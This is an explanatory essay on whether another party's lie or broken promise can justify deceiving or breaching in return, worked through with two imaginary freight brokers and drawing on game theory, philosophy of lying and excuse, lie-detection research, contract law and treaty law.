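# When others lie first: whether reciprocity can justify deception and broken promises

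## The question and the terms

Reciprocity means treating others as they have treated us, returning help for help and harm for harm. Under most moral codes, people should also tell the truth and keep their word. These principles conflict when one party lies or breaks a promise and the other wants to do the same in return. Philosophers, lawyers and game theorists have written about whether the first wrong can justify the second.

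Alder and Birch are two imaginary freight brokers, firms that find trucks for shippers' loads. They have agreed to tell each other truthfully every Monday how many trucks they have free, so that each can decide which loads to accept and what to charge. Last Monday Birch reported four trucks when it had nine. Alder concluded that trucks were scarce and turned loads away. It has since found out the real number and wants to send Birch a false figure next Monday.

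### What deceiving is worth

In a week when both brokers report honestly, each gets 3. A broker that deceives an honest partner gets 5, and the partner gets 0. If both deceive, each gets 1. The table lists Alder's payoff first.

| | Birch honest | Birch deceives |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder honest** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alder deceives** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Alder cares only about a single week. If Birch is honest, Alder gets 3 by being honest and 5 by deceiving. If Birch deceives, Alder gets 0 by being honest and 1 by deceiving. Deceiving is better for Alder either way, and the same is true for Birch, so if both follow their own interest, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Alder would have the same motive to deceive even if Birch had not given a false figure earlier.

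Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess. Staying silent is called cooperating, and confessing is called defecting. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when a player gets the most by defecting alone, less when both cooperate, still less when both defect, and the least by cooperating alone. The brokers' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 follow this order.

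The brokers, however, meet every week. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two of the mathematicians who first studied the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the players did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. Repetition changes the problem because each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. It also matters that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both brokers knew that the agreement would end in week ten, neither would have anything to lose by deceiving the other that week. They would then gain nothing by being honest in week nine, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier week.

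The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A broker following it would start honest, deceive the week after its partner deceived, and return to honesty the week after its partner did. Alder would therefore send a false figure next Monday if it followed tit for tat.

Some arithmetic shows what facing such a partner does to the temptation. Let *p* be the probability, each week, that the brokers will deal again the week after. Against tit for tat from the first week, there are three plans worth comparing:

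- Constant honesty earns 3 every week, an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*).
- Constant deception earns 5 once and 1 a week from then on, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*).
- Deceiving every other week earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − *p*²).

Honesty does at least as well as constant deception once *p* reaches 1/2, and at least as well as alternating once *p* reaches 2/3. No other plan beats all three. So with these payoffs, a broker that expects tit for tat from its partner cannot profit by deceiving if the chance of another week is at least two in three. This result applies to Birch, the partner of a tit-for-tat player. Whether Alder gains by copying Birch's last move depends on what Birch would do next.

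Tit for tat became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in the early 1980s invited game theorists to enter computer programs in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It scored highest, and then won a second tournament against a field of sixty-three whose entrants had all seen the first results. Axelrod attributed its success to the fact that it never defects first, retaliates, forgives, and is easy for other players to read. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), which he wrote with the biologist William Hamilton, argues that cooperation based on reciprocity can take hold in an asocial world and resist invasion once established. Later work has been less favorable to tit for tat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when researchers sorted Axelrod's original entries into groups and had the group winners play off, the programs that had finished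 second and sixth did considerably better than tit for tat.

The table also leaves out an option that real brokers have, which is to stop exchanging figures. Game theorists have studied versions of the dilemma in which a player may decline to play, for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If that payoff is 2, Alder still earns most by deceiving an honest Birch, but against a Birch that deceives, it gets 1 by deceiving and 2 by walking away, so deceiving is no longer always its best move.

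### Lies, deception and broken promises

In the game, deceiving is one move with one payoff, but morals and law distinguish several kinds of deception. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the most widely accepted definition of a lie, which has four parts: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. If Birch counted nine trucks and wrote "four" so that Alder would believe it, Birch lied. If Birch's clerk miscounted, the figure was false but nobody lied. A lie can also be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his captors by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade, unknown to him, is there. By this definition the prisoner lied, and he would have lied even if the captors had not believed him.

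Some philosophers do not require a liar to intend to deceive. On Jennifer Saul's account, a speaker lies if she says something she believes is false while believing she is in a setting where speakers vouch for what they say. If both brokers had stopped believing the Monday figures, and each knew it, Alder could hardly intend Birch to believe a false one, and probably neither would be vouching for its figures. Alder might then say that its false figure was not a lie, whether or not lying requires an intent to deceive. Thomas Carson thinks it would be very odd if a notorious liar could not lie to people who distrust him, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his own definition may have that result. This difficulty does not arise next Monday, because Birch does not know what Alder has discovered and will take its figure at face value.

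Deception is a broader term than lying. To deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief or, on some definitions, to sustain one. Unlike lying, deceiving requires that the attempt succeed. It does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. Alder could write truthfully, "Two of our trucks broke down this week," hoping Birch will infer that Alder is short of trucks when seven others are idle. Philosophers call this kind of misleading truth a palter. Conduct can also deceive, as when someone trying to catch a thief packs a bag as though leaving on holiday.

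The packed bag is also a stratagem, a deceptive move against an opponent that need not involve a lie or a broken pledge. Alder might send two empty trucks north in plain view so that Birch will bid for northern loads and not southern ones. Alder has stated nothing, and if the brokers agreed only to report their weekly capacity truthfully, it has broken no promise either.

A promise creates an obligation. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, says that people make a promise by "communicating the intention of hereby undertaking an obligation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) adds that this obligation, unlike the duty not to harm, is taken on voluntarily and owed to the person promised rather than to everyone equally. Philosophers disagree about where the obligation comes from. H. L. A. Hart held that a promise gives its recipient temporary authority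 over what the promisor does, and that the resulting rights and duties stay between the two of them. Others trace the obligation to the social practice of promising. A broken promise may damage that practice, so on this view people outside the bargain have some stake in whether Alder keeps its word to Birch.

An agreement, like the one between the brokers, is a set of promises that each party makes to the other. Contracts and treaties are agreements with legal force. Birch could have lied about its trucks without breaking an agreement, before the two firms had made one, and it could break the agreement now without lying, by sending no figure. Because the brokers promised each other the truth, a broker that knowingly sends a false Monday figure both lies and breaks its promise. Defection means failing to do one's part in a cooperative arrangement, whether by deceiving or by breaking an agreement,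 so Birch would defect by sending either a knowingly false figure or no figure.

Alder's defection next Monday is retaliatory if Alder defects because Birch defected first. It is urgent if Alder defects because an honest figure would make it lose something serious within days, such as the contract that keeps it solvent, and nothing more honest than a false figure would prevent the loss. When the other side is breaking the rules, urgent defection is the strongest form of what the philosopher Gregory Kavka calls a defensive violation in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983).

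### Four claims that sound alike

"Birch did it first" can support several different defences, and Alder may slide from one to another without noticing.

Alder might mean that its lie is permissible. J. L. Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, describes this sort of defence, in which the accused admits the act but argues that it was right, sensible or at least allowable. Or Alder might mean that the lie is wrong but excusable. On Austin's account, an excuse does not dispute that the act was wrong, but denies that the agent was responsible for it. *Being Fully Excused* gives the now standard contrast, in which an act supported by sufficient moral reasons is not wrong, while an excuse frees someone from blame for an act that is wrong. The distinction is not entirely firm. *Excuse, justification and collapse* considers the worry that many or all excuses could be recast as justifications, and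 finds little hope of decisively ruling this out within morality. Alder still has to choose between the two defences, since the same lie cannot be both permissible and wrong.

Alder may also be talking about Birch. On this reading, "Birch cannot complain" means that Birch lacks standing, the position from which a person may object to a wrong. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, imagine that Jeff and Kate have both cheated on a law school entrance test. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she asks who he is to blame her. Her reply seems fair, but she is still blameworthy for cheating. Kavka likewise says that people who break a rule while others keep it have no right to complain if those others recoup their losses at the rule-breakers' expense, but he sets further conditions for that response to be permissible. How much standing matters is disputed. According to *Why Does Possessing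 Standing to Blame Matter*, standing has no importance for its own sake, but arguing about it is useful because doing so can bring out what was wrong with the original act.

Finally, Alder may mean only that lying is advantageous. This is a claim about the results of lying, over one week or many, and someone with no interest in morals could check it.

Any one of these claims can be true when the other three are false, as small changes to the brokers' case show.

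**Only permissible.** A violent man is looking for one of Alder's drivers, and a clerk at Birch is passing him the Monday figures without Birch's knowledge. Alder leaves the driver's truck out of its count and loses a load as a result. Most people, though not Kant, would say that Alder may tell this lie, but it is not in Alder's interest. Birch has always been honest, so it has done nothing that would stop it from objecting, even if the objection turns out to be mistaken once Alder explains.

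An act is **only excusable** when it is impermissible but the violator deserves to be excused. Kavka allows that this may be true in close cases. Suppose Alder is days from missing its payroll and lies to Birch, which has been honest, and Birch's loss is slightly greater than the one Alder is trying to escape. Alder may deserve to be excused, but Birch is free to complain. Birch also finds out and ends the agreement, which leaves Alder poorer than if it had been honest.

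Suppose Birch has been falsifying its figures for months. Alder doesn't know this and lies to Birch out of spite. A customer they share hears of Alder's lie and leaves. Alder did wrong, has no excuse and lost money. But Birch, like Jeff, is badly placed to reproach anyone for a false figure, so Alder's lie is beyond Birch's complaint, though the customer can still complain.

Birch has been honest throughout the agreement. In the last week, Alder lies and gets 5, when honesty would have brought it 3. The lie is **only profitable**. No emergency forced Alder to lie, and Birch has every right to object.

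Alder's actual case is harder than these, because Birch's false figure might bear on all four claims at once and support each to a different degree. Anyone judging it has to answer the following questions, in this order:

1. Did Birch break faith? The figure was false, but did Birch know that, and did it mean Alder to rely on it?
2. If it did, what happens to the agreement? Does the breach end Alder's promise, suspend it, or leave it standing?
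3. Apart from any agreement, does Alder still owe the truth to someone who has lied to it?
4. Does Alder face a serious and imminent loss that nothing more honest would avert?
5. If Alder's reason is instead that Birch defected first, can that reason justify defecting in return?
6. Which means may Alder use: a stratagem, a lie, or a broken pledge?
7. What will Birch, and other brokers who hear of it, come to expect, copy or claim as permitted?

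## Establishing that the other side broke faith

If Birch's false figure was a clerk's miscount, Birch deceived nobody. If Alder then deliberately sent a false figure next Monday, it would be the first to deceive and would be breaking the agreement. Birch, believing itself wronged, might well deceive Alder in return. So Alder has to find out whether Birch broke the agreement before asking what a breach entitles it to do.

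### Why a report can turn out false

Several different stories could explain why Birch reported four trucks when it had nine.

| | What happened at Birch | Did Birch break faith? |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest error** | A clerk miscounted. | No, though Birch may have been careless. |
| **Inability** | The dispatch system was down, so Birch sent Friday's number. | No, if it told Alder that the number was old. |
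| **Change of mind** | Birch had set five trucks aside for a customer, then released them at noon. | Not by sending the figure, which was true at the time. It may have owed Alder a correction. |
| **Disputed reading** | Birch thought "free" meant trucks with a driver on shift. | That depends on what the brokers agreed, but Birch did not lie. |
| **Lie** | Birch knew the real number and meant to mislead Alder. | Yes. |

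A change of mind is more serious when someone has promised to do something. If Birch promised on Monday to lend Alder two trucks on Thursday, meant it, and then gave them to a customer who paid more, it broke its promise without lying. If it never intended to lend them, it also lied on Monday. Both cases look the same to Alder on Thursday, when the trucks don't arrive.

Inability is the easiest of these to forgive, and even some birds seem to forgive it. *The excuse principle can maintain cooperation through forgivable defection* reports that pied flycatchers, which help their neighbours drive off predators, follow a form of tit for tat but forgive neighbours they perceive as unable to help.

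Disputed readings are probably common. Boyd and Mathew (2021), who model how reciprocity survives disagreement, point out that contracts usually leave things unspecified and that people often have to guess what a partner expected of them. People also tend to interpret rules in their own favor. Birch has a motive to read "free" narrowly when it wants to look short of trucks, and Alder has a motive to read it broadly when it wants an excuse to retaliate, though both may be sincere.

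### What a failed check is worth

Alder has the true number for last Monday. In most weeks it would have only an imperfect check, such as sending someone past Birch's yard to count the trucks. Suppose that 5% of Birch's reports are false, that the check catches 90% of false reports, and that it wrongly flags 10% of true ones. In a thousand reports:

- 50 are false, and the check flags 45 of them.
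- 950 are true, and the check flags 95 of them.

Only 45 of the 140 flagged reports, or about 32%, are false. Most of the alarms are mistaken because Birch's true reports far outnumber its false ones. If half of Birch's reports were false, the same check would flag 450 false reports and 50 true ones, and its alarms would be right 90% of the time. Alder therefore needs more evidence to conclude that a partner has broken faith when that partner has a better record.

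Another check helps a good deal. Suppose Alder also consults an online listing of available trucks, which is as accurate as the yard count and whose errors are independent of the count's. A report that fails both checks is false about 81% of the time. Counting the same yard twice would add much less, since whatever misled the counter the first time would probably mislead them again.

Neither check shows why a report was false. If half of the false reports are honest mistakes, only about 40% of the reports that fail both checks are lies.

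### Judging whether someone is lying

Research on lie detection gives Alder little reason to think it could settle the question of motive by phoning Birch and listening to its explanation. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements, mistaking the other 39% of true statements for lies.

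If those rates held for Birch and 5% of its statements were lies, about 6% of the statements that sounded like lies to Alder would actually be lies, so Alder would have learned almost nothing from the call.

The rates may not apply exactly to Alder's case. The experiments usually used equal numbers of lies and true statements, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes the data with attention to what that even split implies. Bond and DePaulo also left out studies in which the judges already knew the people they judged, whereas Alder has dealt with Birch before and may notice things that a stranger would miss.

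People may also be too confident in their judgment that someone has lied. *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities* (Fernandes, Jonauskaite and colleagues, 2023) notes that people say they can detect lies even though, as a group, they do no better than guessing. Some of their mistakes are predictable. Bond and DePaulo found that people look deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, and *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence. An honest clerk who has badly miscounted and fears losing the account could easily seem both deceptive and incompetent.

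Alder's own plans may distort its judgment too. Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024), in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, had people play an online card game in which they could lie for money and then rate another player's honesty. Players used their own lying to predict whether others had lied, although it didn't help them tell. They underused better evidence, such as how likely the reported card was given the cards on the table. Alder is already thinking of sending a false figure, which may make it more likely to believe that Birch sent one deliberately.

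Experience alone does not seem to solve the problem. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that professionals such as police officers are not significantly better at detecting lies, while structured methods of interviewing and analyzing statements can reach about 70% accuracy. That is an improvement, but if 5% of statements were lies and such a method correctly identified 70% of both lies and truths, only about 11% of the statements it marked as lies would be lies.

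Lie-detection software has had mixed results. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programs trained on interview transcripts were 77% accurate, compared with 59% for expert judges, but they say that such programs vary widely in accuracy and do not transfer well between subjects. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) describes a Michigan State University study in which AI personas were far less accurate than people and often leaned towards calling statements lies. In an experiment with 373 people, Loconte and colleagues found that adding a human judge either worsened a program's results or made no difference. Participants departed more from the program's verdict when its confidence was higher, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying.

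Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, doubts that such cues help much in judging specific statements. Alder would probably learn more from Birch's dispatch sheet than from Birch's tone of voice.

### What errors do to tit for tat

Some mistakes will happen whatever Alder does, and under tit for tat a single mistake can have lasting effects. Suppose both brokers follow tit for tat, and one Monday Alder's clerk types the wrong number. The next week, Birch sends a false figure in return, while Alder tells the truth because Birch did the week before. The week after that, they swap roles. Each gets 5 one week and 0 the next, an average of 2.5 instead of 3, until one of them makes another mistake.

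Now suppose that every week each broker has the same small chance of doing the opposite of what tit for tat prescribes. Alder's move this week copies Birch's move last week, which copied Alder's the week before, and so on back to the start. Birch's move this week belongs to a separate chain of copies. Each slip switches one chain from honesty to deception, or back. After enough slips, each chain is equally likely to be in either state, regardless of the other, so the brokers spend a quarter of their time in each of the four boxes of the payoff table. Each broker's average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

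Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the same formula for the general case. Rarer slips lead to the same long-run average, but more slowly. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, had already shown that tit for tat performs drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of error. The problem is mostly theoretical for two brokers who deal with each other for a year and slip once a decade.

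**Generous tit for tat** always answers honesty with honesty but lets some defections pass. Molander showed that some generosity can repair the damage without exposing a player to exploitation. The safe amount depends on the payoffs. Let *g* be the share of defections that Alder forgives, and suppose Birch is considering sending one false figure and then returning to honesty.

- In the week of the false figure, Birch gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2.
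- In the following week, Alder retaliates with probability 1 − *g*. Birch, now honest, then gets 0 instead of 3, so its expected loss is 3(1 − *g*).
- The false figure does not pay as long as 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, which means that *g* can be at most 1/3.

Constant deception is easier to deter. It would earn Birch 5 in the weeks when Alder forgives and 1 in the others, an average of 1 + 4*g*. That exceeds 3 only if Alder forgives more than half the time. Alder can therefore forgive at most one defection in three, and somewhat less if the brokers might stop dealing with each other.

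When both brokers forgive a third of the time, a single slip leads on average to two retaliations before the feud ends. In a 1992 simulation of competing strategies, Nowak and Sigmund found that those closest to constant defection did well early on, then a strategy close to tit for tat spread, and finally a generous version displaced all the others. But a generous strategy forgives lies as readily as clerical errors, and Boerlijst and colleagues say that it does very poorly in a population of defectors.

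**Contrite tit for tat** makes the player that defected by mistake responsible for restoring cooperation. Each player has good or bad standing, which here means a record of conduct, not the right to complain. A player that defects without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A player in good standing keeps it when defecting against one in bad standing. A player using this strategy cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other player is not.

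If Alder sends a false figure by mistake, it accepts one false figure from Birch without sending another in return, and both go back to honesty. Each earns 5 over the two weeks instead of the 6 it could have earned. The table shows who sends a false figure each week after a single mistake.

| Week | Tit for tat, after Alder slips | Contrite tit for tat, after Alder slips | Contrite tit for tat, after Birch misreads an honest figure |
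|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | Alder | neither |
| 2 | Birch | Birch | Birch |
| 3 | Alder | neither | Alder |
| 4 | Birch | neither | Birch |

Contrition has an advantage over generosity against defectors, since it can invade a population of them as well as tit for tat can. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that mistakes can even make reciprocity more secure. When there is always some chance of error, a modified tit for tat can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that other strategies cannot invade once everyone uses it. Constant defection can be stable too. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generosity is highly effective when the other players have not adapted to errors, but contrition restores cooperation faster when they have.

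But contrition works only if the player who made the mistake knows it. In the last column, Alder was honest, but Birch wrongly thought otherwise. Birch sends a false figure as punishment, Alder sees an unprovoked attack and punishes it, and the feud continues as it would under ordinary tit for tat. Another strategy, Pavlov, avoids this by being honest whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. After one misreading, two Pavlov players are both honest again by the fourth week. However, Pavlov is honest every other week with a constant deceiver, who averages 3 against it, as much as an honest partner would get.

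### Asking, verifying and warning

Alder could be making the same mistake as Birch in that last column. Several things would suggest that it is:

- **Birch acted on its own figure.** If it turned loads away that Monday as though it had four trucks, it probably believed that it had four.
- **The errors do not favour Birch.** A careless clerk will sometimes report too many trucks and sometimes too few.
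- **The false figure is out of character.** Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, take up this problem for computer players, and their approach uses a player's regular behaviour to tell an accident from a real change.
- **Birch says that Alder started it.** Two honest firms that disagree about the facts can each believe this.
- **Alder's evidence is mostly an impression.** Birch sounded nervous, or Alder would have lied in its place.

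None of these is conclusive. A careful liar might turn a few loads away for show, and anyone's first lie is out of character.

The easiest remedy is for Alder to ask Birch how many trucks it had free last Monday and how it counts them, preferably before revealing what Alder knows. If Birch made a mistake, it can then discover the mistake, and if the two firms define "free" differently, Birch's answer will probably show this.

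Alder should then check the answer against something Birch does not control, such as a customer's records. If they still disagree, they can ask someone else to decide. In Boyd and Mathew's model, a player who perceives an unjustified defection calls an arbitrator, and whoever loses the ruling falls into bad standing, including an accuser whose complaint was groundless. Both players act on the ruling even if they think it is wrong. The arbitrator need not be very accurate. When the partner gains three times what the cooperator gives up, about 75% accuracy is enough if errors are rare and about 80% if they are common, but a coin flip is not accurate enough. The brokers would have to agree to accept rulings and find someone who knows enough about both firms to make them.

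Alder can warn Birch by saying what Alder believes happened and what Alder will do if it happens again. An honest Birch can then correct the record, and a contrite one can make amends, but a dishonest one may simply apologize and carry on. *When it's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) includes such fake apologizers in a model of guilt, in which guilt either makes apologies more trustworthy or lowers the payoff from apologizing. An offer to pay for the loads that Alder turned away would be better evidence of sincerity than an apology alone.

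Alder loses little by waiting for answers. If it is honest next Monday and Birch deceives it again, Alder gets 0 when it could have had 1. It can reduce that loss by ignoring Birch's figure, since its promise to report truthfully didn't oblige it to believe Birch. If Alder instead retaliates against an honest Birch that plays tit for tat, it gains 2 that week, loses 3 the next, and starts a cycle of retaliation.

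Suppose Alder asks, and Birch repeats that it had four trucks free and defines "free" just as Alder does. A customer they share then confirms that Birch offered it eight trucks within minutes of sending Alder the report. Birch knew it had more than four trucks and wanted Alder to believe otherwise, so it both lied and broke the agreement. A miscount, a broken dispatch system or a different reading of the agreement could not explain the offer, and Birch hardly had time to change its mind.

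## Working out what a breach does to an agreement

Whether Birch's breach frees Alder to break the agreement too depends on how the two firms' obligations are connected. If the brokers made two independent promises, each firm must keep its promise even if the other breaks its own. Birch should then make up for its lie, and Alder should still send a true figure next Monday. If the brokers made one agreement whose obligations depend on each other, Birch's breach may release Alder from its part.

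### Two promises or one agreement

Suppose in January Alder told Birch, "We will send you true figures all year, whatever you do," and Birch then made the same promise. Birch's lie last Monday would not release Alder from its promise, because by saying "whatever you do," Alder accepted the risk that Birch would be dishonest. If Alder lied in return, both firms would have broken their promises.

People rarely promise in those terms. More likely, one broker said, "Let's tell each other the truth about our trucks," and the other agreed, without either adding "whatever you do" or "if you do." Yet if Birch lied every week for months, few people would expect Alder to keep reporting truthfully.

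On the usual view, even this casual arrangement is an exchange of promises. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert challenged that view in 1993, arguing that some typical agreements create obligations with three features that no exchange of promises can produce together. The obligations are simultaneous, since both parties take them on at the same moment. They are unconditional, since each party simply has to do its part. They are also interdependent, which means roughly that neither party's obligation can exist without the other's.

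The brokers could exchange promises in several ways, and each seems to lack one of these features.

| What the brokers promise | Unconditional? | Interdependent? |
|---|---|---|
| Each promises to be truthful. | Yes | No |
| Each promises to be truthful if the other is. | No | Yes |
| Alder promises to be truthful if Birch will promise the same, and Birch does. | Yes | No |

Suppose two brokers, Alder and Birch, each promise to be truthful only if the other is. If both lie on the same Monday, neither has broken its promise, because neither condition was met, but surely both have broken their agreement. Making Alder's promise depend on Birch's promise, rather than on Birch's truthfulness, avoids this problem. But once Birch has promised, the condition is met for good, so Alder must be truthful even if Birch lies.

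Gilbert concludes that an agreement is a joint decision. The brokers decide together that both will be truthful, and their obligations come from a joint commitment, which they create together and neither can ordinarily cancel alone. Gilbert's 2015 lecture *Joint Commitment* extends the idea to acting together and to social conventions. On this account, Alder could not leave the agreement just because it had changed its mind, and only Birch's default could release it.

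Defenders of the usual view reply that in Gilbert's examples the parties exchange promises only in a weak sense. *Agreement as Joint Promise* (2011) places the interdependence in the parties' motives: each promises because it believes that it will do so if, and only if, the other does. This explains why Alder promised, but it doesn't show that Alder's promise lapses when Birch breaks its own, since a promise can outlast the reason for making it.

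An exchange of promises might also work if it included a clause about past conduct. Suppose each broker promises to report truthfully every Monday until the other has lied. On the first Monday, each has to be truthful whatever the other does that day, so if both lie, both have broken their word. If only Birch lies, Alder is released from the promise starting the next Monday. Gilbert could object that people making ordinary agreements have no such clause in mind, and that the clause would not help when the agreement is to do something only once.

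Alder does not need to settle this dispute, because Gilbert's account and a promise with a lapse clause both make Alder's obligation depend on Birch's conduct. It needs to know whether the brokers made their obligations depend on each other. If they never discussed it, someone has to work out what they meant.

### From "promise for promise" to material breach

English judges took a long time to resolve that problem. In *Nichols v. Raynbred* (1615), the seller of a cow sued for the price. The court held that he did not have to show that he had delivered the cow, because the bargain was "promise for promise". The buyer had promised money in exchange for the seller's promise, which he already had. If the cow never arrived, the buyer could bring a separate action.

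According to Stoljar's *A History of Contract at Common Law* (1975), this rule stopped people from escaping a debt because of a small failing on the other side. In a 1608 case, a man agreed to buy all the iron from a furnace, received large quantities, then refused to pay the balance because the seller had not shown that he had delivered all of it. The court made him pay. But the rule caused trouble when neither side had yet done anything, because it favoured whoever sued first. In 1655 the seller of some land won a claim to £2,000, payable as an annuity, without even offering to transfer the land.

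The judges had largely moved away from this approach by the time of *Kingston v. Preston* (1773), in the Court of King's Bench. Kingston had agreed to work for Preston, a silk merchant, for a year and a quarter. Preston would then hand his business and stock to Kingston and a partner, and Kingston would provide good security for the £250 monthly instalments on the stock. Kingston did not provide adequate security but sued Preston for keeping the business. His lawyer argued that the promises were independent, so Preston should hand over the business and sue separately for the missing security. Preston's lawyer replied that this would leave Preston relying on the credit of a man who was admittedly worth nothing.

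Lord Mansfield, giving judgment, said that promises in a contract can be related in different ways:

- They can be independent, so that one party's breach does not excuse the other, and each can sue for its own losses.
- One can depend on the other, so that nobody has to perform the later promise until the earlier one has been performed.
- They can be due at the same time. A party who is ready and offers to perform can then sue the other for refusing.

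Mansfield said that the category depends on "the evident sense and meaning of the parties". Preston had plainly not meant to give up his business on trust, so he won. Stoljar points out that Mansfield gave shape to ideas that earlier judges had been developing, especially in disputes over sales of shares.

The Monday figures seem to belong in the last category, since each broker sends its figure in exchange for the other's. But the breach was last Monday and Alder is asking about next Monday, so it needs to know whether a breach of part of an agreement releases the other party from the rest.

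Mansfield took up this problem in *Boone v. Eyre* (1777). A man bought a West Indian plantation and the people enslaved there, then refused to pay because the seller did not have title to all of those people. Mansfield held that the buyer had to pay and could claim damages for the shortfall. A breach released the other party only if it affected the whole of what that party had bargained for, rather than just part of it.

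Stoljar complains that this test did not specify how large a part had to be. In 1789 a court let the buyer of an estate withdraw because the seller had cut down the timber, which was the buyer's main reason for wanting the estate. But in *Bettini v. Gye* (1876), an employer could not dismiss a singer who had arrived late for rehearsal, even though the singer had expressly agreed to be on time. Stoljar also thinks the test works better for contracts that one side has performed than for contracts that neither side has begun. A builder who has finished a house late may get nothing for his work if the owner can refuse to pay. If nobody has started building, both sides still have what they began with. The brokers' future exchanges are more like the unbuilt house, because if Alder stops sending figures, Birch does not lose payment for anything it has already done.

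Modern contract law uses the term material breach for a breach serious enough to let the other party suspend or end its own performance. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an unofficial statement of American contract law that courts often follow, lists several considerations for deciding whether a breach is material:

- how much of the expected benefit the injured party has lost
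- whether compensation could make up for the loss
- how much the party in breach would forfeit
- how likely that party is to put things right
- whether it acted in good faith

Most of these factors count against Birch. Truthful figures were the whole benefit of the agreement, and Birch lied deliberately, then repeated the lie when Alder asked. In Birch's favor, Alder knows of only one falsified figure, and money could probably make up for the loads Alder turned away. A court might reasonably call the breach material, though it would be less likely to if Birch had confessed and offered to pay.

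Even then, the agreement would not necessarily be over. Under the *Restatement*, the injured party may withhold its own performance while a material breach remains uncorrected, but its duties end only once it is too late for the other side to correct the breach. A party with reasonable grounds to expect a serious breach may also ask the other side for an assurance that it will perform. It may suspend its own performance while it waits, if that is reasonable, and if it gets no adequate answer within a reasonable time, it may treat that as a refusal to perform.

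### When states break treaties

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) sets a similar rule for treaties, although states often have no court that can compel them to follow it. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without a ground that the Convention recognises, or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the brokers' agreement were a treaty, a figure that arrived an hour late would not be a material breach. A false figure probably would be, although lawyers disagree about whether a minor violation of an essential provision is enough.

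When one state materially breaches a treaty with another, the treaty remains in force, but the other state may invoke the breach as a ground for ending it or suspending all or part of it.

The victim's options are narrower when an agreement has more than two parties. Suppose a third broker, Cedar, had joined the agreement, and Birch had lied to Alder. By Article 60's rules, Alder could suspend the agreement between itself and Birch if the breach specially affected it, but it would still owe Cedar the truth. Alder and Cedar could also agree to suspend or end the agreement, either with Birch alone or among all three. Alder alone could suspend the agreement towards everyone only if one party's material breach radically changed the position of every party. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since a state that secretly rearms endangers all the others.

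Under the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to suspend or end a treaty must also notify the other parties in writing of what it intends to do and why. Except in cases of special urgency, it must then give them at least three months to object. If one does, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, either side can usually begin conciliation. The International Law Commission, in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which the Convention was based, explained that such safeguards were needed because the facts behind a claim of breach are often disputed, and a state might otherwise allege a breach as "a mere pretext for getting rid of an inconvenient obligation".

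Hungary's dispute with Czechoslovakia over dams on the Danube shows how a state can mishandle its response. The two countries had agreed in 1977 to build the dams together, but Hungary stopped work on its share, and Czechoslovakia began preparing to divert the river by itself. In May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it was ending the treaty. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the notice was premature, because Czechoslovakia did not commit a material breach until October 1992, when it put the diversion into operation. The court also held that Hungary had undermined its right to end the treaty because it had broken the treaty first. It found that the treaty was still in force even though both countries had failed to comply with it.

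Similarly, if Alder secretly sent a false figure, the brokers could both have broken an agreement that neither had ended.

Paragraph 5 of Article 60 also makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially those that forbid reprisals against them. A material breach does not entitle a state to suspend or end these provisions. If one side in a war abuses its prisoners, the other must still treat its own humanely.

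These protections survive a breach partly because they benefit people who did not commit it. A captured soldier has no control over how his government treats its prisoners, so withdrawing his protection would punish him for someone else's conduct. States at war also constantly accuse each other of violations, and if each accusation could suspend the protections, they would tend to disappear when people most needed them. A state's duty to follow these rules does not depend on another state's compliance, even if it accepted them in exchange for that state's agreement.

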